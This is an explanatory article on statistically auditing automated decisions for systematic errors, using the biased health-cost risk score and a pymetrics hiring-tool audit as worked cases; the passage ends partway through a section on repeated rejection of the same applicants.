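# Auditing AI decisions in bulk to find systematic errors that no single case reveals

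## Why errors shared by many decisions escape case-by-case review

Auditing automated decisions in bulk means collecting a system's decisions about thousands of people and testing statistically whether they err in the same direction for the same kinds of people. Hospitals, courts, tax offices, employers and lenders use such systems, sometimes to decide outright and often to produce a score that staff act on. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk-assessment tool before deciding whom to release ahead of trial. They add that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's accuracy figures, because the vendor usually developed the system for a different population, task or setting. Whoever uses the system therefore has to check its decisions in the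 setting where they use it.

Some of an AI system's errors will affect only a single case, such as when a clerk mistypes an income or a scan comes out blurred. Others are systematic, meaning they recur in the same direction across many decisions because the decisions share a cause, such as one model or one training target. For instance, a health-care risk score that predicts cost instead of illness will consistently underrate sick people whose care has cost little.

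The usual safeguard is a person who reads the file, whether a supervisor, an appeals officer or a judge. This review works reasonably well against accidental errors but is weak against systematic ones, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of how people read.

### What the reader of one file can judge

A reviewer with one file can judge whether a decision is defensible by checking whether the facts are right, the decision follows the rules and the stated reasons support it. Suppose a lender refuses 12% of applicants from one district and 10% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Among 1,000 applicants from the first district, 120 are refused, 20 more than at the other district's rate. The extra 20 are probably borderline cases, where either decision is defensible, and nothing in the files marks them out. A refusal is only 1.2 times as likely at a rate of 12% as at 10%,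 so a single refusal is almost no evidence of which rate applies. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model's accuracy and its disparities between groups exist only with respect to a particular dataset.

Readers also explain single cases away. The law professor Brake, in *Perceiving Subtle Sexism*, describes a 1986 experiment in which the psychologist Faye Crosby and colleagues asked male college students whether a company discriminated against women. Students who read the material case by case perceived less discrimination than those who saw it all at once. Crosby's explanation is that a reader who sees one underpaid woman thinks of an innocent reason, such as seniority or education, and that these reasons become less credible once the reader sees the whole table. Male students are a narrow sample, but the mechanism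 doesn't depend on ill will. Even the whole table may not be enough if it is poorly laid out. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, an experiment with pay data from ten departments of an invented company, readers easily noticed departments where the better-qualified sex earned less, but had more trouble detecting underpayment where the better-qualified sex still earned more.

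Professional reviewers also seem to let such errors through. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, some from a model that left both out, and some had no advice. Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Some may have followed it knowingly, because they earned more when the applicant they chose performed well and the discriminatory model was more accurate (over 91% against under 85%). EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends continuously monitoring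 outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which would show them rates they can't see in a single file.

Reading more files helps only if the files are a fair sample and somebody counts what is in them. Appeals do not provide a fair sample. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that US federal courts review about 3% of the disability rulings of Social Security judges, and that claimants choose all of those cases because the government cannot appeal. The courts therefore never see a claim that a judge wrongly granted. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a recommendation by ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, warns against relying on appeals alone to measure quality, since the appealed cases may be unrepresentative. It separates appeals, which correct individual cases, from quality assurance,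 which also looks for problems across a whole programme. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) traces this distinction to the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued soon after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court ruling on hearings for welfare recipients, that fair hearings would not be enough to make decisions accurate.

Random sampling removes the bias of appeals but does not guarantee better decisions. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of draft opinions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare checked drafts with unchecked ones, and found no appreciable effect on later appeals or remands (cases sent back for a new decision). They attribute the failure to the programme's design, in which meeting the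 official accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors, so the result is stronger evidence against this programme than against reading files in general. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) explains that data on many decisions can help the agency find the few issues behind an outsized number of errors and deal with each issue once.

### How shared errors add up

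If 10,000 risk scores are each off by about 2 points, some too high and some too low, and the errors are independent, they largely cancel. The total is typically off by about 200 points, because the sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number. If every score is 2 points too low, the total is off by 20,000 points.

Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and correlation measures where. Let each of N decisions have an error with variance v (the average squared distance from the mean), and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two decisions. The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances plus a covariance, r·v, for each of the N·(N − 1) ordered pairs:

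Variance of the total = N·v·(1 + (N − 1)·r)

If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1% have an expected total of 100 errors, and v is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the errors are independent, r is zero, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10. Nearly all such batches contain between 70 and 130 errors. If r is 0.01, which most people would dismiss as negligible, the bracket grows to about 101 and the standard deviation to about 100, ten times as large as with independent errors.

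A correlation of that size can arise easily. Suppose a vendor ships one of two versions of a model, with equal chance. One makes no errors and the other is wrong 2% of the time. The average error rate is still 1%, and the correlation between any two decisions is about 0.01. A batch of 10,000 decisions now contains either no errors or about 200. A reviewer who draws 30 files at random from the faulty version will find no errors more than half the time.

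Dividing the formula by N² gives the variance of the average error, which has a part that shrinks as N grows, (1 − r)·v/N, and a part that does not, r·v. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for groups of trading agents in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and call the second part a floor. Across seven language models responding to 64 trading scenarios, they report a floor of 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. The algebra also applies to the decisions of one lender or hospital, but the 0.010 figure does not, because it comes from separate models.

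Correlation between models also limits how many errors a second model can catch when it checks the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Models used as judges tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

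### The rates and the tools

An example helps distinguish the basic rates. A benefits office has 1,000 claims, 100 of which are actually wrong, and its system flags 150 for investigation.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision (in this case 150 of 1,000, or 15%). The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags (80 of 900, or about 9%). The false negative rate is the share of wrong claims that it misses (30 of 100, or 30%). People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are mistaken, which is much higher here (80 of 150, or 53%).

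A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, overall or in each group. If 30% of the claims with a certain score turn out to be wrong among younger claimants and 15% among older ones, the score is not calibrated across the two groups.

An outcome is whatever later turns out to be true of the person or case, and audits differ mainly in whether they need outcomes. Laufer and colleagues note that selection rates require only the decisions and each person's group, while accuracy requires outcomes, which can take years to arrive for a loan. Some outcomes never arrive, because repayment, for example, can be observed only for people who got a loan. Outcomes that are visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions are called selective labels.

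Bulk auditing relies mainly on four tools. An outcome audit compares many past decisions or scores with what later happened. It requires stored decisions, outcomes and a reliable way to link the two. A disparity test compares decision rates or error rates between groups. It requires group membership, or an estimate of it, and comparing error rates also requires outcomes. Drift detection compares recent data with data from a reference period. Dated inputs and outputs are enough to detect a shift in either, but detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes also requires the outcomes. A control chart plots one statistic over time, such as the weekly refusal rate, with limits that trigger an alarm when chance is no longer a good explanation. It requires data in time order and a baseline for setting the limits.

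### How many decisions a comparison needs

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same refusal rate in a sample, even if the system treats them alike. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. Requiring significance limits false alarms. A test can also miss a real difference, and its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists.

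The two ideas together fix the size of an audit. With n people in each group and true rates p₁ and p₂, the observed difference has a standard deviation of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level raises a flag when the observed difference exceeds about 1.96 of these standard deviations. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. Solving for n gives:

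n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For refusal rates of 10% and 12%, the square is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.090 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 3,840 people per group. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples that number. The last column below assumes an office that decides 500 cases a month from each group.

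| Refusal rates | People per group | Months of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 14% | 1,030 | 2 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 8 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 29 |
| 10% and 10.5% | 58,000 | 116 |

An audit with 1,000 people per group has about a 30% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 10% and 12%, and one with 100 per group has about a 7% chance. Finding "no significant difference" in an audit that small is very weak evidence of equal treatment. Including more people from the majority group can't make up for having too few from the minority. If the minority has the 12% rate, the audit needs at least 2,070 of its members to detect the gap reliably, however many others it includes.

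*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates that if a system gives 40% of people a negative decision, a group of ten needs eight such decisions before the disparity is statistically significant. Some groups are so small that even the most extreme disparity would not reach significance. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, 28 refusals out of 28 in one group would still happen by chance slightly more than 5% of the time, too often to be significant at the 5% level.

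Fixed thresholds avoid these calculations. The best known is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that such a rule ignores sampling error, so it flags small groups because of random fluctuation and can miss real disparities in large ones. The lender in the earlier example approves 88% of one group and 90% of the other. The ratio is 0.98, which passes whether the lender has decided a hundred cases or a million.

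Significance tests can also mislead, and more data makes the problem worse. A test compares the decisions with a benchmark of what fair decisions would look like. If the benchmark is flawed, a large enough sample will show a significant disparity even when the decisions are fair. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated cities that were built to be fair but had legitimate differences between neighbourhoods. A benchmark that left out those differences flagged 11% of the cities at a sample size of 400, 16% at 800 and 21% at 1,600. The correct benchmark flagged about 5% at every sample size, as expected at the 5% significance level. A significant disparity is therefore a reason to investigate both the decisions and the benchmark.

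The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. This is usually acceptable for one model over one period, since the shared cause is constant and its effect is what the auditor wants to measure. The assumption is harder to justify when the auditor extends the result to other versions or years. With a correlation of 0.01, 3,840 decisions under a single shared cause then provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

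### What case review still does better

A statistical audit can show that a system refuses one group more often without showing why. Reading the files often reveals the cause. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* defends court review largely because judges who see many appeals can trace a run of bad decisions to a biased immigration judge, or to agency guidance that distorts disability rulings, and press the agency to act. Judges also correct individual decisions, which statistics alone cannot do. The Social Security Administration asks to take back about 15% of the disability cases that reach federal court because it has concluded that it cannot defend the rulings.

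Statistics can help choose which files people read. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by an estimate of the bias in each one. The top 5% of the list contained 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% in a random selection of the same size. The ranking depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and errors that the estimate does not measure will be at the bottom. ACUS sees the same trade-off in human quality review, where targeted selection may miss unfamiliar problems and random selection may spend staff time on sound cases. It advises agencies to consider using more than one method.

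Some errors are too rare to detect by comparing rates. A fault that affects one decision in 50,000 will appear only about twice in 100,000 decisions. But a reviewer can prove such an error from a single file if, for example, it shows that the system stopped a woman's pension because it matched her to a dead person with the same name.

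## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known outcome audit of an automated score examined a commercial product that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared patients' scores with their later health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the score's inputs, its training target and a record of what happened to the patients afterwards.

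The score helps select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospital in the study rationed them by score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctor, who decided after looking at further information. In an interview for Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that the hospital ran the score three times a year and never considered roughly the bottom half of patients. He added that, by the maker's estimate, the product screens 70 million people a year.

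The model that produced the score used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. It did not use race.

### Holding the score fixed

The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Many appeared in more than one year, so the data covered about 100,000 patient-years.

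The researchers tested calibration by group. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is calibrated across the two groups when, at every value of R,

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E stands for the average. In practice the auditor sorts patients into bins by score, averages the outcome in each bin separately for each group, and looks for a gap between the two curves. The answer depends on which outcome the auditor puts in the place of Y.

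Black patients were in much worse health than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

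The gap between Black and White patients with similar scores nearly disappeared when the outcome was cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the score against cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have approved it.

Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the patient-years but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which implies that roughly 4.5% of Black and 2.8% of White patient-years qualified automatically. Under the four-fifths rule, that gap would have counted as a disadvantage to White patients. But Black patients in the sample were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and a score that ranked people by illness would have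 selected more of them.

The audit needed a large sample mainly because so few patients were near the cut-off. The top 3% of scores contained about 3,000 patient-years, of which about 530 belonged to Black patients. The sample-size formula from the previous section also works for averages if the two groups' variances replace the term in square brackets. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 3 in each group, detecting a difference of one condition 80% of the time takes about 140 people per group. A hospital a tenth the size would have about 50 Black patient-years above the cut-off and about a 60% chance of detecting the gap. It would also have to wait a year after scoring for the outcomes. Smaller samples may be enough for the narrower task of choosing between targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports doing so with 1,024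 records from the same case, half from each race.

### Why spending understated illness

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to the relationship between doctors and patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered. The audit does not show how much each cause contributes.

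A model that predicts spending accurately will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient, even if race is not among its inputs. The pattern extends beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found in US national survey data that, among the tenth of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than White patients, and that models trained on those data inherited the bias.

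### What a different target would change

To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a programme without the health gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

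The researchers based this figure on swaps that relied on patients' actual health, which a model can only predict. People often misread it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. When the researchers did replace the target, the effect was smaller. They trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the data, each with a different target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients at or above each model's 97th percentile.

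| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first row differs from the commercial score's 17.7% because the researchers trained their own cost model on this hospital's patients. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. That group accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, but the drop matters only if the programme's purpose is to find expensive patients.

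Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain that difference. Selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison does not test the doctors' judgement alone. But the doctors had each patient's records, and the result fits the earlier evidence that people who review one file at a time miss errors of this kind.

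A hospital that has only cost data can reduce the error by removing inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an input does harm when, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy (here, cost) and falls with the outcome that matters, or the reverse. Past spending is plausibly such an input, because among equally sick patients it mostly reflects who gets care. They trained two cost models on a synthetic version of the hospital data, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients.

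### Whether the health measure is biased too

A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illness goes unrecorded, and the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. US evidence on diabetes suggests an error in this direction. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

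The direction isn't the same for every disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used data from 186,449 British volunteers who all gave blood when they joined a research project, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. The condition was missing from the records of 19% of participants with blood results in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range. Among participants with anaemia, 57% of those who were non-white already had it on record, compared with only 36% of those who were white. If the same were true at the US hospital, diagnoses of anaemia would exaggerate the gap. Diabetes showed the opposite pattern, as it was recorded more slowly for non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics, and kidney disease showed no clear difference by ethnicity. The volunteers were healthier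 than the general population and used a different health system, so the American diabetes result is probably the better guide to the American audit.

Laboratory values don't depend on diagnosis, but they have other problems. Hospitals have results only for patients they tested. If Black patients tend to get tests only when they are quite ill, their average results will make the group look sicker than it is. Jeong and colleagues note that HbA1c can be higher in Black people than in others with the same blood sugar, so part of the 0.6-point gap may not reflect illness. Blood pressure does not have that problem, and it also indicated that Black patients were sicker at the same score. That finding therefore looks secure, though the exact size of the difference is less certain.

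The remedy has the same weakness, because a model trained on diagnoses learns to predict who gets diagnosed. Jeong and colleagues used models to select 10% of the participants without a diabetes record for testing. Selecting with a model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of the non-white participants with diabetes-range blood sugar, compared with 89% for a model trained on the blood tests. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) builds the target for an illustrative diabetes model from both a blood test and people's answers about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. The paper warns that a target based on the answers alone could make a model underestimate risk in groups with less access to care.

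### Who chooses the yardstick

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the product as Impact Pro, replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The reply is accurate, and cost was an ordinary choice. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that an actuarial society also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and that saving money is one aim of the programmes.

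The programmes do not lower spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost, and that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

No automatic check can settle which target is right. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that want to run such audits, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advise asking what decision the score informs and writing down the "ideal target" before touching the data. The auditor then plots that target against the score for each group and tests the gap between groups at the cut-off. In one hospital's emergency department, the triage system partly predicted how many resources a patient would use.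 Doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the system caught those conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients. Tax agencies face a similar choice when they decide what their models for selecting returns to audit should predict.

Whoever sets the standard for an audit can also decide its result. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit which starts after an institution has fixed the objective may certify an unequal policy. They want every audit report to state who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the goal. People could still disagree about goals, and about which fairness measure to apply when several conflict, but this information would have exposed the substitution of cost for need.

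### What happened afterwards

Before publication, the researchers took their results to the developer, Optum, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost and kept the rest of the model. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The revised model was experimental, and the researchers hoped to develop it further for a future release. Optum publicly thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

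On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They relied on a state law that bans insurers from using discriminatory algorithms (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). In December, senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about such bias (Becker's Hospital Review, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

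Several insurers asked the researchers to check their own systems. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund in 2023 that every cost-predicting algorithm they examined there was biased, and that he expected the same fix to work. Most of the organisations had no list of the algorithms they used and nobody responsible for them. When the team suggested listing the algorithms and measuring how each performed, every organisation said it sounded like a lot of work.

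Audit rules have since spread unevenly beyond health care. In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu cited as examples New York City's mandatory bias audits for some hiring tools and the EU AI Act's assessments for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the start of those assessments while it completes the standards.

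## A hiring tool that looked fair on average and unfair job by job

The audit of the health-care score depended on knowing how ill patients later became. Auditors of hiring tools have no such record, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, so they usually compare selection rates. The result can reverse depending on which decisions they count together. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. They found no disparity large enough to concern a US regulator when they counted all the applications together, but found dozens when they tested each position separately.

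Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and on average about 58% of applicants did. The researchers could not see the employers' final decisions, but they treat the other 42% as rejected because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, far more than recruiters can read.

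The games do not reveal an applicant's name or school, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before releasing it. Outside researchers, paid by the company, inspected seven models and confirmed that it had constrained them in this way during training. But a model that treats groups alike in its developer's data may not do so among the people who later apply. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because pymetrics gave them its records under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication.

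### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The four-fifths rule comes from the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Because the rule ignores sampling error, Bommasani and colleagues also required statistical significance, following the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Suppose the most-selected group has n₁ applicants and selection rate s₁, the other group has n₂ applicants and rate s₂, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Then

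z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The denominator is the typical difference chance would produce if both groups had the same true rate. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level.

In the pooled data, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But chance cannot explain the gap. The study's percentages imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White applicants, which gives the gap a z-score of about 41. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published their own pooled analysis and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

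### How pooling hides a disparity

The 1978 guidelines apply to each job separately. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, the researchers imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the two patterns can cancel exactly:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
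|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Both | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job separately, with a z of about 6.5. A Black applicant rejected for the finance job isn't helped by the fact that the tool favors Black applicants for the warehouse job.

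The real data contained few reversals this stark. After correcting for the number of tests, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.6%) and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%), but on White applicants in only 4 of 877. Pooling hid the failing positions mostly by averaging them with the many that passed. Even grouping positions by occupation usually hid them. Management jobs had an average impact ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, although 15% of the positions failed. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation that failed as a group for Black applicants, with a ratio of 0.65 across eight positions.

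The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

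Testing each position separately at the 5% level wrongly flags about one fair position in twenty, so 772 fair positions would produce about 39 false alarms. Before correcting for this, the researchers counted 136 positions (17.6%) with adverse impact on Black applicants. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

The procedure uses each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × (rank / number of tests). The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and every result ranked before it. An invented example with five positions shows how this works:

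| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant without correction | Significant with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The position at rank 2 doesn't meet its own limit but still counts, because the one at rank 3 meets its limit. The older Bonferroni correction, which controls the chance of even one false alarm, would set every limit at 0.01 (0.05 divided by five) and keep only the position at rank 1.

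With a 5% limit, about four of the 82 flagged positions may be false alarms, meaning positions whose true rates are equal. The limit does not cover a position with a true ratio of 0.85 whose observed ratio fell below 0.8 by luck.

Anyone estimating how common adverse impact is among a vendor's clients needs to correct for multiple testing. An employer with a single position runs only one test, so it has nothing to correct. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate employers whose positions show adverse impact.

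### What the separate tests miss

Splitting the data also leaves each test with fewer people. If the average position's 2,404 applicants matched the overall racial mix, about 86 would report being Black and 342 White. If the model recommended 58.3% of the White applicants and exactly four fifths of that rate, 46.6%, of the Black applicants, the formula would give a z of about 1.95, so the test would miss the disparity about half the time.

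The correction makes detection harder still. With 82 significant results in 772 tests, the limit would be a p-value of about 0.005, or a z of 2.79. For a position of average size, the chances of detection are roughly as follows:

| True impact ratio | Without correction (z of 1.96) | With correction (z of 2.79) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 87% |

More applicants would improve the odds if the true ratio were 0.7. If it were exactly 0.8, they could never raise the odds above about half, because chance would put the measured ratio above 0.8 about as often as below it.

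The number of applications per position also varied greatly, so the average describes few real jobs. The 82 flagged positions received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with about 170 in the other tested positions. The models for large jobs may have been worse, but the same pattern would appear if disparities were equally common in all jobs and the test could detect them only where many people applied.

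The test for Black applicants excluded another 974 positions, mostly because fewer than 30 applicants per position had reported their race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, so some employers probably have no race data at all. About 60% of all applicants have no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact for this reason. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who do not.

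The results do not amount to a count of violations of US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Even for an American job, a disparity is only the start of a case. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out the three steps that courts generally follow under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination:

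1. The person suing shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing must then prove that an alternative would have met that need with less disparity and without undue hardship for the employer.

The pymetrics study addresses only the first step. The researchers had no independent measure of how well the models picked good employees, and they could not tell whether pymetrics might have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost. Laufer and colleagues explain that such alternatives often exist, because many models can be equally accurate and still select groups at different rates. Proving that one exists is hard because the person suing usually lacks the training data, the computing power and access to the model. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small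 models and extrapolating to estimate how much a large model could reduce disparity without losing accuracy. They have tested the method only on synthetic data.

### Repeated rejection of the same people

A vendor that serves many employers can also cause a problem that has nothing to do with race. If its models favour similar traits, the same person may be rejected everywhere. Comparing groups cannot reveal this, so Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people rejected everywhere with the share they would expect if each decision were independent.

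Suppose someone applies to three positions with rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the person is rejected for all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. The researchers calculated this product for each person's set of positions. They then averaged it over everyone who had sent the same number of applications and compared the average with the share of those people who were not recommended for any position.

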